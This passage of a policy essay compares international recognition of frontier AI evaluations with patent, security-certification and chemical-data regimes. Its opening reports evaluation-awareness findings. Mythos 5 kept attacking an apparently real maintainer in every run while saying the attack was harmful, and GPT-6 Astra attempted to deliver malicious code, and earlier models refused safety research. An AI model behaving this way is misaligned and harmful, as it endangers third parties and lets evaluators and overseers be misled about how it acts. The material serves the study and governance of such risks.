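The institute also read the models' reasoning, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Mythos 5's notes mentioned that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while those of more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. When the institute asked each model afterwards what the exercise had been for, Mythos 5 identified a test of conduct in 45% of its answers, and the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models behave better or have only become better at noticing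 tests.

Suspicion can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes the whole scene is simulated may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. Nobody knows how many of those attempts it would have made on the real internet.

Interviewing the model does not settle the matter either. In a replay of the July incident, the institute added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually agreed that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every run. Evaluators who questioned the model would have written the opposite report from those who watched it work.

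AI models seem to be increasingly aware of being tested. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where it treats a conversation as a test and lets that influence what it does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares the published figures: 32% of audit conversations for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how differently the models would have behaved if they had not been aware. A second institute would need that estimate before it could reuse the results.

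### How long a result lasts

If a checkpoint has completed The Last Ones, no later test can undo that finding, but a finding that a model cannot do something holds only until someone finds a better way to elicit the ability. Patent searches have a similar asymmetry, since a document that defeats a claim does so permanently, while a clean search can be overturned by a document it missed. But that document must be older than the application. AI evaluations have no such cut-off, because someone may invent a better prompting method or tool next year. The AI Security Institute's first-year review listed outside advances of this kind, along with new tools and fine-tuning (additional training for a particular purpose), as reasons to test a model again.

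In practice, a new model usually arrives first. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 at the beginning of September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so each of the first two was current for ten to twelve weeks. For the first time, Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the British institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. When Mythos 5.1 was released, the institute's own findings therefore concerned the model it had just replaced.

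Even evaluators with early access can fall behind. METR (2026) published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on the day of release, but the observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR referred readers to a fuller assessment it had published four days earlier.

The value of an old test result depends on what has changed since. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) compares two scores on SWE-bench Verified, 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, though the tests used different prompts and tools. On a saturated benchmark, the same change of model might barely affect the score, so the paper rejects any fixed discount for age. Behavior can change between models too. In UK AISI's tests, earlier models often refused to help with AI safety research, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did.

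An expiry date in months would therefore be arbitrary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that the Abu Dhabi company G42 promises internal reports on the abilities of its most advanced models at least every six months. Anthropic went through three versions of Mythos in five months. It would be better to name in advance the events that reopen a result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) suggests several, including saturation, leaked questions and changes to the model.

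According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), evaluators who reopen a result can often keep their task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the system. They need new evidence for claims about the model's answers. Patent offices do the opposite, reusing each other's findings while each keeps its own method.

### One deposit for every country

Patent law has also had to deal with inventions that a written description cannot fully specify. Suppose a chemist finds a soil bacterium that makes a useful dye. She can describe its shape and what it feeds on, but nobody could recreate it from her description, and another soil sample may not contain it. Many countries therefore require her to deposit a sample of the living cells as well. Depositing one with every patent office would be impractical because the offices are poorly equipped to store and preserve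 biological material (WIPO, 2015).

Governments settled this in the Budapest Treaty of April 1977. The chemist deposits her bacterium once, with an "international depositary authority", usually a scientific collection of living cultures. Every member state that allows or requires such deposits must then accept this one, wherever the collection is. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Budapest Treaty*, there were 53 of these authorities in February 2026, including three each in China, Russia and the United States. A collection qualifies when its own government assures WIPO that it meets, and will continue to meet, the treaty's requirements. The treaty also sets uniform rules for distributing samples, so a scientist in another country can work with the chemist's bacterium itself.

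The treaty requires states to accept only that a particular sample has been in a particular collection since a particular date. A deposit in Russia counts for this purpose in the United States, and vice versa. Each patent office still decides for itself whether the bacterium is new and inventive.

### A frozen copy with a fingerprint

Suppose a developer could do the same with a model, depositing a copy of its weights with a recognised institution on 1 March. Who could safely hold such a file is a separate question. The institution runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The institution publishes the string with the date, and every institute that tests the model prints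 it in its report.

This would fix the model's identity. Every reader would have seen from two different fingerprints that there were two Mythos Previews, and METR's readers could have checked whether "Model 3 Early" was the model that Anthropic released. A file suits this purpose better than a bacterium, which can mutate or die in storage.

The copy would also help evaluators find out why scores differ. Suppose an institute in London scores the model at 60 in March, and one in Tokyo scores it at 75 in September. Without the deposit, evaluators might not know whether the developer had improved the model or the Tokyo team had tested it more skilfully. If both reports carry the same fingerprint, the difference must come from chance or from how the two teams set up their tests.

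Leaked questions would matter less too, because the deposit date would work a little like a filing date. The copy's training ended before 1 March, so its weights cannot contain the answer to a question that someone wrote in April. The evaluator would still have to stop the model from looking up the answer online.

The fingerprint would not show that the public is using the deposited model, because customers reach the model through the developer's servers and never see the file. As a partial check, Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" many times and average the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. These averages form a rough signature, which in their experiments could reveal a single step of additional training. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the access points they could reach on a large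 marketplace for models return these probabilities. These values also fluctuate when the model has not changed, so a mismatch can be strong evidence but not proof. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers and tests it on 131 access points.

A fingerprint can also be too strict. Companies often save money by running a model with its numbers rounded, which gives the file a new fingerprint whether the model answers almost exactly as before or noticeably differently. Somebody would have to decide how much a model's answers may change before it counts as a new model, and then test the rounded model against that limit.

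Depositing a model's weights would not settle how to elicit its capabilities. Institutes in London and Tokyo could test the same file, reach different results and both be right, because a model can perform better with a larger budget. If the developer also deposited its prompts, tool software and token limits, a later institute could rerun the old test exactly, but it still wouldn't know what the next prompting method will bring out. Each new version would also need its own deposit and tests, about every ten weeks at Anthropic's recent pace.

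The surrounding system is the hardest part to freeze, because it should keep changing. The British tests of GPT-5 were meant to lead to repairs, and OpenAI's repairs made the tested system out of date. Patent law can forbid the engineer to improve her application because the text only has to define what she owns, but a rule that stopped a developer from repairing a tested model would leave its users less safe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that organisations building on another company's model may be unable to keep it fixed, because the supplier can update it without telling them.

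A deposit would therefore need to include a dated log of every change to the system prompt, safeguards and tools. With both the deposit and the log, an institute with an older report could see what had changed since the test and repeat the affected parts. Developers already keep much of this information for their own use, but no rule requires them to share it with the institutes that test their models.

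## Secrecy and the cost of a wrong result

With a deposit and a log of changes, one institute would know exactly which model another had tested, but it would also need to see the test to judge the result. Patent offices seldom have this problem, because WIPO publishes international applications after about 18 months and the five largest offices let anyone read their examination files. A Japanese examiner who doubts an American decision on the bicycle brake can look up the car manual and the American examiner's argument.

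A patent office's mistake also costs other countries very little. Together, these two facts support a simple argument for relying on foreign findings:

1. An authority can check the evidence and reasoning behind another's result.
2. If the result is wrong, the harm stays within the territory of the authority that acted on it.
3. So an authority risks little by using another's findings.

Both premises hold for nearly all patents, but neither is safe for frontier models.

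### Inventions that stay secret

Suppose an American inventor applies for a patent on a coating that hides aircraft from radar. If the head of an interested government agency thinks that publishing the application would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). While the order is in force, the patent office does not publish the application, grant a patent, or forward an international application to WIPO. Under WIPO's *PCT Receiving Office Guidelines*, every country's office likewise sends no copy to WIPO or to the searching authority if national security rules prevent it. A foreign examiner who searches for the coating will not find the application, and may grant somebody else a patent on it.

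The Patent Cooperation Treaty allows all this, because Article 27(8) leaves states free "to apply measures deemed necessary for the preservation of its national security". Many states also restrict where their inventors may file first. WIPO's list of these states includes Armenia, which restricts the filing of inventions made in the country, and Azerbaijan, which restricts applications containing state secrets.

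Article 73 of TRIPS makes a similar exception for trade law. A WTO member need not disclose information if it considers the disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It may also take action it considers necessary to protect those interests in matters of nuclear material, arms supplies, war or another "emergency in international relations". The exception has limits, as a WTO panel found in 2020 in a case against Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could keep a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not that it could refuse to prosecute a pirate station that was copying the broadcaster's programmes, because the refusal had nothing to do with the emergency.

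Allies can still share secret inventions. NATO members agreed in 1960 to protect the secrecy of one another's defence inventions. One type of American secrecy order lets the inventor apply for patents in countries that have a suitable security agreement with the United States, including Britain and Australia.

Few inventions require secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) reported that 5,784 applications were under American secrecy orders at the end of the 2017 fiscal year. The patent office imposed 132 new orders that year, 39 of them on private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest. The office receives about 600,000 applications a year, or roughly 4,500 for each new order, so examiners can rely on each other's files almost all the time.

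### When the answer key is a recipe

Sensitive cases make up a large part of frontier AI evaluation. The British and American institutes tested models' hacking and biology capabilities in their first joint exercises in 2024, and the European code of practice requires evaluations to cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

To test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, evaluators need questions about making one and correct answers to grade the replies, so the answer key is itself a recipe. The log of a successful hacking test may also contain a working attack. A patent search report is harmless by comparison because every document it cites was already public.

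### The American order of June 2026

The United States has dealt with part of this problem by classifying the tests. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It required several departments to set up two things within 60 days.

The first is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

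The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

On paper, then, the government gets an early look but no veto. The order still matters to other countries because of who conducts the review. CAISI belongs to the Network, but its parent agency, NIST, is only one of several bodies to be consulted under the order. An intelligence service, which rarely publishes its methods, makes the final decision.

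The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, as it could on NIST's drafts. The firm also reasonably expects that developers outside the United States, or their governments, may object to sending models to an American intelligence agency.

A foreign institute would have even less information than the developer. It might learn that the NSA had placed a model above the threshold, but not what the threshold was or what the model had done to exceed it. Errors could also last longer. In the Network's pilot, three institutes found the fault in Singapore's mathematics score by comparing results and reading each other's code. Only people with a security clearance could do that with a classified benchmark.

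### What the government did next

Ten days after the order, the government used a different legal power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic in a letter on 12 June to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and keep foreign nationals from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled access to both models three days after releasing them. The British institute ran Mythos 5 in July in the hacking test that went wrong, so the ban had evidently eased for the institute by then.

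On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime. The Center, a think tank, often criticises the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The order did not create a licensing power, and the export ban did not rest on it. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its newest models, and refusing the request would have been bold.

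In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that summer, so the instruction, if it is still in force, apparently does not cover Chinese models.

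Officials finished the framework in early August and went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes. Only the participating companies were to see the details. Some leaked out through Axios' *Scoop* (2026): during the review the models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare, listed the same question as open in mid-October. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

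### Sharing part of a test

Canada's institute has proposed a less drastic approach, which it calls selective disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), argues that evaluators should share information openly, except for dangerous datasets, methods for defeating safeguards, and questions that would become useless if they leaked into training data. It adds that how much evaluators withhold should depend on the reader.

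Suppose the Canadian institute tests a model with 200 questions about dangerous viruses. The public would learn who wrote the questions, how the institute checked them, the score with its margin of error, and perhaps two invented sample questions. Trusted governments could receive the real questions under security controls. The developer would get a detailed account of the model's weaknesses, including the prompts that got past its safeguards, so it could fix them.

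Under this scheme, the first premise would hold among trusted governments and partly fail for everyone else. Deciding whom to trust is the hard part. The Canadian institute gives the Network's members as an example of suitable recipients, while the American order lets the US government and the developer choose the partners. Thurnherr (2025) took a position between the two in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposing that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

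An institute that tests a model on the developer's servers may reveal its secret questions to the developer. If the developer hands over the model instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect both sides, and that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator.

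Institutes could learn something about each other's tests without exchanging any questions. The institutes in London and Ottawa could each write a secret test for the same ability, run it on the same six models and compare the rankings. Similar rankings would give each institute some reason to trust the other's test, while different rankings would mean that at least one test needed another look. But the comparison would not reveal a weakness that both tests shared.

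### Where the harm lands

Suppose the Canadian patent office wrongly grants the engineer her original broad claim, for any bicycle drum brake with a spring-driven wedge. Canadian companies that make such brakes have to pay her or stop, at least until a court throws out the patent. Japanese makers are unaffected unless they sell in Canada. If the Japanese office made the same mistake by copying Canada's decision, Japanese courts could throw out the Japanese patent.

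A wrong result about an AI model can do harm far from the institute that produced it. Institutes do not formally clear models today, but a government or developer may treat a report without alarming findings as clearance. If an American institute fails to discover that a model can help someone make a virus, and the developer releases the model, people in Britain are in danger even if their government did not rely on the institute's report.

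A wrong result can cost more in AI evaluation than in patent examination, which seems to give governments some reason to be slower to rely on each other's AI tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any one institute would miss a model's dangerous weakness 20% of the time, and that releasing the model with that weakness would cost each of ten countries £50 million. A second, independent test cuts the chance of missing it from 20% to 4%. If the developer repairs whatever the institutes find, the second test is worth 16% of £500 million, or £80 million, to the ten countries together, which is more than a second patent examination could be worth.

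But the country that runs the second test gets only its own share of the benefit, £8 million. If the test costs £10 million, no country would pay for it alone. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the test to another, for the same reason that the test is so valuable. Patent offices don't have this problem, because a country that catches a bad patent keeps the whole benefit. Ten governments could solve the problem by sharing the cost, which gives them a reason to cooperate that patent offices never had.

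The numbers hold only if the two institutes make mistakes independently. Institutes that use the same software, questions and prompting methods will tend to miss the same things, just as the Patent Prosecution Highway could spread one examiner's error. Common methods make results easier to compare but make the second test less valuable. For dangerous abilities, institutes might do better to agree on how to report results but keep some of their tests different.

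Because harm from AI models can cross borders, each government also has a stake in how well the others test them. Canada loses nothing if Kenya's patent office examines brake patents carelessly, but it could suffer if an institute anywhere missed a weakness in a model about to be released. A government that trains foreign evaluators is therefore partly protecting itself. The European Patent Office also trained examiners abroad, but Europe's gain was mostly commercial.

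A false alarm in one country also affects others. When the American government blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5, customers in other countries lost access to the models, and their governments had no say in the decision.

### Allies: Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia should be an easy case for sharing secret tests, because they are close allies with a long record of sharing intelligence. Their institutes ran hacking tests together in the Network's third exercise, using puzzles that anyone can download. The exercise showed that they could work to a common method, but neither had to reveal a secret test.

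Britain and Australia both depend on models made elsewhere. Australia did not have Britain's early access to Mythos, so it could read the British and American findings but could not check them with its own test.

The second premise has already failed for Australia. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not hear of it until September. No institute is known to have cleared the agent, so the case shows that an AI agent can cause harm in another country, but not what a wrong clearance would do. Australia needed a warning more urgently than a test report. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. An ally would benefit fully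 only if those reports also reached the governments of affected countries.

Britain's access to new models depends on American permission as well as on the developers. The September request to withhold new models from the British institute came from Cairncross's office. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Whoever first gets access to a model that is good at hacking can start finding and repairing flaws in their own software before others can, so even friendly governments may want to go first. Patent offices do not compete in this way, because an office gains no advantage from reading an application first.

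Britain regained its access after 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, and calls for Britain to develop domestic firms that can test models for uses such as critical infrastructure. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security. Among allies, then, the main obstacle so far has been access to the models, with distrust of each other's methods a smaller one.

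### Rivals: an American test of a Chinese model

Secrecy has not prevented the United States from testing Chinese models. CAISI has evaluated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it did not need Z.ai's cooperation to test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the test questions. A rival country can therefore evaluate an open-weight model on better terms than an ally that has to ask a company for access.

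This works only after release, when it is too late to fix the copies already in circulation. The American framework does not help. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relies on developers' cooperation and leaves out open models. In that article, Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, says it was never the right tool for the leading Chinese models. The Chinese government cannot download Mythos, and it is hard to imagine Washington approving a request for early access.

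Beijing would also have trouble checking what CAISI publishes. Z.ai or a Chinese institute could repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. But one of the least flattering results for GLM-5.2 came from CAISI's private software benchmark, so a Chinese reader who suspects that an American agency chose tasks to suit American models has no way to check.

Rivals can exchange warnings more easily than clean results. If American evaluators tell Z.ai that a certain prompt makes its model explain how to spread a virus, the company can test the prompt without having to trust the Americans. If they report that they looked for such prompts and found none, Z.ai has to trust that they searched thoroughly, because outsiders cannot measure their effort. But a prompt that proves the danger also lets the recipient exploit it, so each side would probably share only warnings it judged safe to reveal, such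 as the fact that a type of safeguard had failed.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither side has to reveal a benchmark to report an incident. Both would have a reason to use the channel if, for example, criminals were using a model from one country to attack hospitals in the other.

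Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute could act as an honest broker on technical questions, since it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. The idea is attractive for testing methods, which Britain already publishes, but less convincing for the tests themselves, because Britain could lose its early access to American models if Washington thought the results were reaching Beijing.

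## Accepting another country's result as binding

One authority accepts another's result as binding if it has promised in advance to act on results of that kind, may not reopen the question the other has answered, and attaches legal consequences to the answer. Two patent offices can read each other's files while each keeps the right to disagree. If a Japanese examiner reads an American decision on the bicycle brake, finds it convincing and allows the same claim, the examiner has used the American finding without being bound by it. The American result would be binding if Japanese law obliged the office to allow whatever the Americans had allowed.

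A country can accept another country's test data, its certificate that a product meets a standard, or its decision to give somebody a legal right. Patent offices almost never accept each other's decisions. Governments have gone further in accepting each other's computer security certificates and chemical safety data.

### Where a foreign grant counts

The EPO, whose grant can cover all its member states, is the main exception in patents. It has had 40 members since Moldova joined on 1 June 2026, according to WP Thompson's *Republic of Moldova becomes 40th contracting state*. The members can accept its grants because they wrote its law together and supervise it through a council on which each has a seat. They also keep some recourse, since courts can cancel a European patent after it is granted.

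Some countries accept the EPO's grants without belonging to it. EPO's *Validation states* reports eight such agreements since 2010, of which those with Morocco, Tunisia, Cambodia, Georgia and Laos are now in force. If the brake engineer asks for validation in Morocco while applying for her European patent, and pays the fee on time, the European grant will protect the brake there too, although no Moroccan examiner has judged it. Moroccan law then governs the patent, according to the office's guide for applicants (EPO's *Chapter 2*), and Moroccan courts hear any dispute about it (Mondaq's *The geographic coverage of European patents keeps growing*).

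These are small markets. Together with Moldova, the five countries have 83 million people, about as many as Germany, according to epi Information's *Extending the Positive Impact of the European Patent System Through Validation*. Moldova accepted the EPO's decisions without having a vote from 2015 until it became a member.

Since 1997, Hong Kong has let the owner of a patent from the Chinese office, the British office or the EPO (if the European patent covers Britain) register it there. The owner files one request after that office publishes the application and another after it grants the patent. Hong Kong's registry checks the papers but does not search the prior art again. In December 2019 the city also started examining applications filed there directly, and it kept the older route open.

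Less than two weeks later, Singapore closed a similar route for applications filed from 1 January 2020. Applicants there had been able to rely on a grant from one of several foreign offices, including the American, Japanese and European ones. Singapore's examiner checked a few points of local law but did not judge novelty or inventive step again. Singapore ended the route because it wanted every patent to meet its own standards, and it could do so because it had hired enough examiners to become a searching authority under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. Applicants can still send in a foreign search report, but the local examiner uses its findings to reach an independent decision.

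### Why the large offices do not return the favour

Small patent offices accept the results of large ones, but not the other way around. Cambodia recognizes European patents through validation, and its office can also grant a matching patent based on an American one. To examine every application itself, the office would need specialists in dozens of technical fields, mostly to serve foreign applicants.

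The EPO would gain almost nothing by accepting Cambodian grants in return. Few inventors file in Cambodia first, and the EPO already employs thousands of examiners. European companies would also have to respect patents granted under a standard that European governments do not control.

Large patent offices would save a great deal of work by accepting each other's grants, but applicants would then go to the easiest office first. De Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated that the American office's threshold for granting a patent is well below Japan's. If Japan had to accept American grants, applicants could avoid its higher threshold by applying in the United States first.

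Accepting each other's results as binding would lower the standard even if the five largest offices were equally strict. If each office had an even chance of allowing a borderline invention, an applicant who needed only one success in five independent examinations would get it 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The offices could prevent this by allowing only one examination for each invention, but they would have to agree on who does it and by which rules, which is close to founding a common office, as the Europeans did.

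### A certificate for a firewall

Governments that buy firewalls or smart cards want some assurance that the products are secure. In the 1990s several Western governments merged their separate security criteria into one set, the Common Criteria, and in 1998 five of them agreed to recognise each other's certificates. The arrangement had 33 participants after Belgium and Jordan joined in December 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

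Suppose a French company wants to sell a firewall to a German ministry. The company writes down what the firewall protects and which attacks it should withstand, and a private laboratory tests the product against that description. A national body must have accredited the laboratory after checking its competence and impartiality, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. France's cybersecurity agency oversees the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate. Germany's agency, the BSI, recognises the certificate without repeating the tests.

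The BSI can rely on the French agency because other members have assessed it. Before a country may issue certificates, experts from other members follow one of its certifications from start to finish, and members repeat the assessment from time to time. Belgium and Jordan joined as "consuming" members, which recognise certificates but issue none, much like Morocco in patents.

The Common Criteria grade the thoroughness of an evaluation from level 1 to level 7, and the arrangement limits which levels members have to recognise. At level 2 the laboratory relies mostly on the developer's design documents, repeats some of its tests and does a modest search for weaknesses. At level 4 it also examines source code, and at level 7 the developer has to supply mathematical proofs about the design. Under the 2014 version of the arrangement, members recognise evaluations only up to level 2, or those that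 strictly follow a joint specification for one type of product (BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*). If the French firewall passes at level 5, Germany has to recognise only the part of the work that belongs to level 2. The limit used to be level 4. A smaller group of European countries agreed to recognise much higher levels for products such as smart cards, for which they had worked out detailed common methods.

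The arrangement also exempts national security, so a member may refuse a certificate for a system that will handle classified information. Recognition does not oblige any government to buy the product.

Both limits would matter a lot for frontier models. Governments worry most about hacking and weapons, where evaluators need their deepest tests and the United States has classified its own tests. An arrangement copied from the Common Criteria would probably cover the light automated tests and leave the deeper ones to each country.

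### Safety data for a pesticide

For chemicals, governments accept less from each other but apply the rule more broadly. In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. It requires each member to accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand also take part fully, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*.

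The test guidelines specify the procedure for each test. To measure short-term harm to fish, for example, a laboratory keeps groups of fish in water containing different concentrations of the chemical for 96 hours and calculates the concentration that kills half of them. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory manages and records its studies. One named person is responsible for each study and approves a written plan before it starts. Staff keep the raw records, a separate quality team checks the work, and the laboratory archives everything so that an inspector can reconstruct the study years later. Regulators introduced such rules after American inspectors in the 1970s discovered that laboratories had faked safety studies.

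The laboratory may belong to the company that sells the chemical, as the system relies on inspection rather than independence. Each country's monitoring authority inspects the laboratories on its territory, and every ten years inspectors from other countries visit to evaluate the authority. A country with good reason for doubt can ask another whether a particular laboratory complies. If a government rejects a study made under the system, the OECD encourages the company to report it.

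Governments must accept the data "for assessment purposes", but each still decides what to do about the chemical. The European Union withdrew the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because it was reaching groundwater at more than 0.1 micrograms per litre, the European limit for any pesticide. The American limit for atrazine in drinking water is 3 micrograms per litre, and American farmers went on using it. The two governments wanted different margins of safety, so more shared data would not have settled their disagreement.

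OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates net savings of more than €309 million a year. According to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, this is €317.9 million in savings minus €8.8 million in costs, and laboratories also need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals. These figures cover the OECD's whole chemicals programme, including common report formats and computer predictions of toxicity. The OECD was assessing its own work and relied partly on surveys of governments and industry.

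Testing one new pesticide ingredient costs a company about €21.5 million, while a government needs about two person-years to review the results. Countries that accept test data from abroad avoid repeating the expensive tests. Each country still does its own review, which costs far less and is the part governments most want to control.

| Arrangement | What a country accepts | Who checks the source | What the country still decides |
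|---|---|---|---|
| Validation of European patents | A decision to grant | The EPO's own members | Whether its courts uphold the patent |
| Common Criteria | A certificate, up to a ceiling | Experts from other members | Whether to buy the product, and whether to trust it with secrets |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | Test data | Inspectors from other countries | Whether and how people may use the chemical |

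### Britain, Europe and the AI Act

No government has agreed to accept another's AI evaluations as binding, but a few proposals would move in that direction. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest that the EU's AI Office and the British institute could recognise each other's evaluation results and accredit evaluation developers in consistent ways. They list these ideas in a table and leave the details to policymakers. They would keep some work separate, including tests that use sensitive information and, in some cases, the setting of risk thresholds, because Britain may tolerate different risks from the EU.

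Recognition would matter more in the EU than in Britain. The AI Office enforces a law, so a British finding could have legal effect in Europe, for example as evidence that a developer had met its duty to evaluate a model. Thurnherr and colleagues think that the British tests for chemical and biological risks could help developers show compliance in this way. Britain does not require developers to have their models tested, so there would be no British rule for a European finding to satisfy. The EU also refused Britain's request for general mutual recognition of product testing when the two negotiated their trade agreement in 2020.

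Under the EU's AI Act, a testing body from outside the EU may do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that an EU country has designated to check products against EU rules (European Commission, *Article 39*). The EU must first have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the same requirements as European ones or ensure equivalent compliance. The related recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, connects this provision to the EU's commitments on technical barriers to trade.

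A Canadian body authorised under Article 39 would test products against European rules, so Europe would accept the Canadian assessor but not Canada's standards. Article 39 is also in the chapter on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Frontier models come under a separate chapter on general-purpose models, so Article 39 does not cover the tests that the AI institutes run. The EU would need new law, or at least a new policy at the AI Office, to accept those tests in the same way.

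The AI Office could still become something like the EPO, because it already supervises general-purpose models for all 27 EU countries. A country outside the EU with no institute of its own could decide to follow the Office's findings, as Morocco follows the EPO's. Countries with leading developers have little reason to do so, just as Japan has little reason to accept American patents.

### Who may test, and who checks the testers

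The firewall and pesticide examples both depend on vetted laboratories. No comparable vetting exists yet for AI evaluators. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous outside assessments and that standards for qualifying or accrediting assessors are at an early stage. Without technical standards to follow, assessors design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. As its membership would suggest, the Forum prefers outside testing that developers arrange when they think it appropriate.

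*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a scale similar to the one in the Common Criteria, with four assurance levels that range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. Auditors at any level would need secure access to information that developers do not publish. If countries adopted the scale, they could start by recognising each other's audits at the lowest level and extend recognition to higher levels as they gained experience. However, the models most in need of a trusted foreign audit would usually need one above the lowest level.

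Anthropic (2026), a policy framework published in June, proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo testing by outside evaluators. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that the framework also covers standards and licensing for these evaluators and safeguards against developers seeking out a lenient one.

Mutual recognition would make such shopping much easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten institutes has a 20% chance of missing a certain dangerous weakness, that their misses are independent, and that all of them must accept a clean result from any one. A developer who tries all ten and publishes only the best result has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean result (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the developer had to publish every result, the weakness would almost certainly be revealed, because the chance that all ten miss it is close to zero. A recognition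 agreement would therefore need to require developers to publish every result, or to assign each model to one institute in advance.

Someone would also need to check the testers' supervisors. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 has the same officials set the standard for hacking ability and decide which models meet it. A fellow featured in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that no outsider with technical expertise can catch their errors, and that nobody has set criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" under the order. A foreign government would have no way to tell whether such a partner was competent, whereas under the Common Criteria, Germany could ask to see how France supervises its laboratories.

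### Amodei's proposal and the power to block

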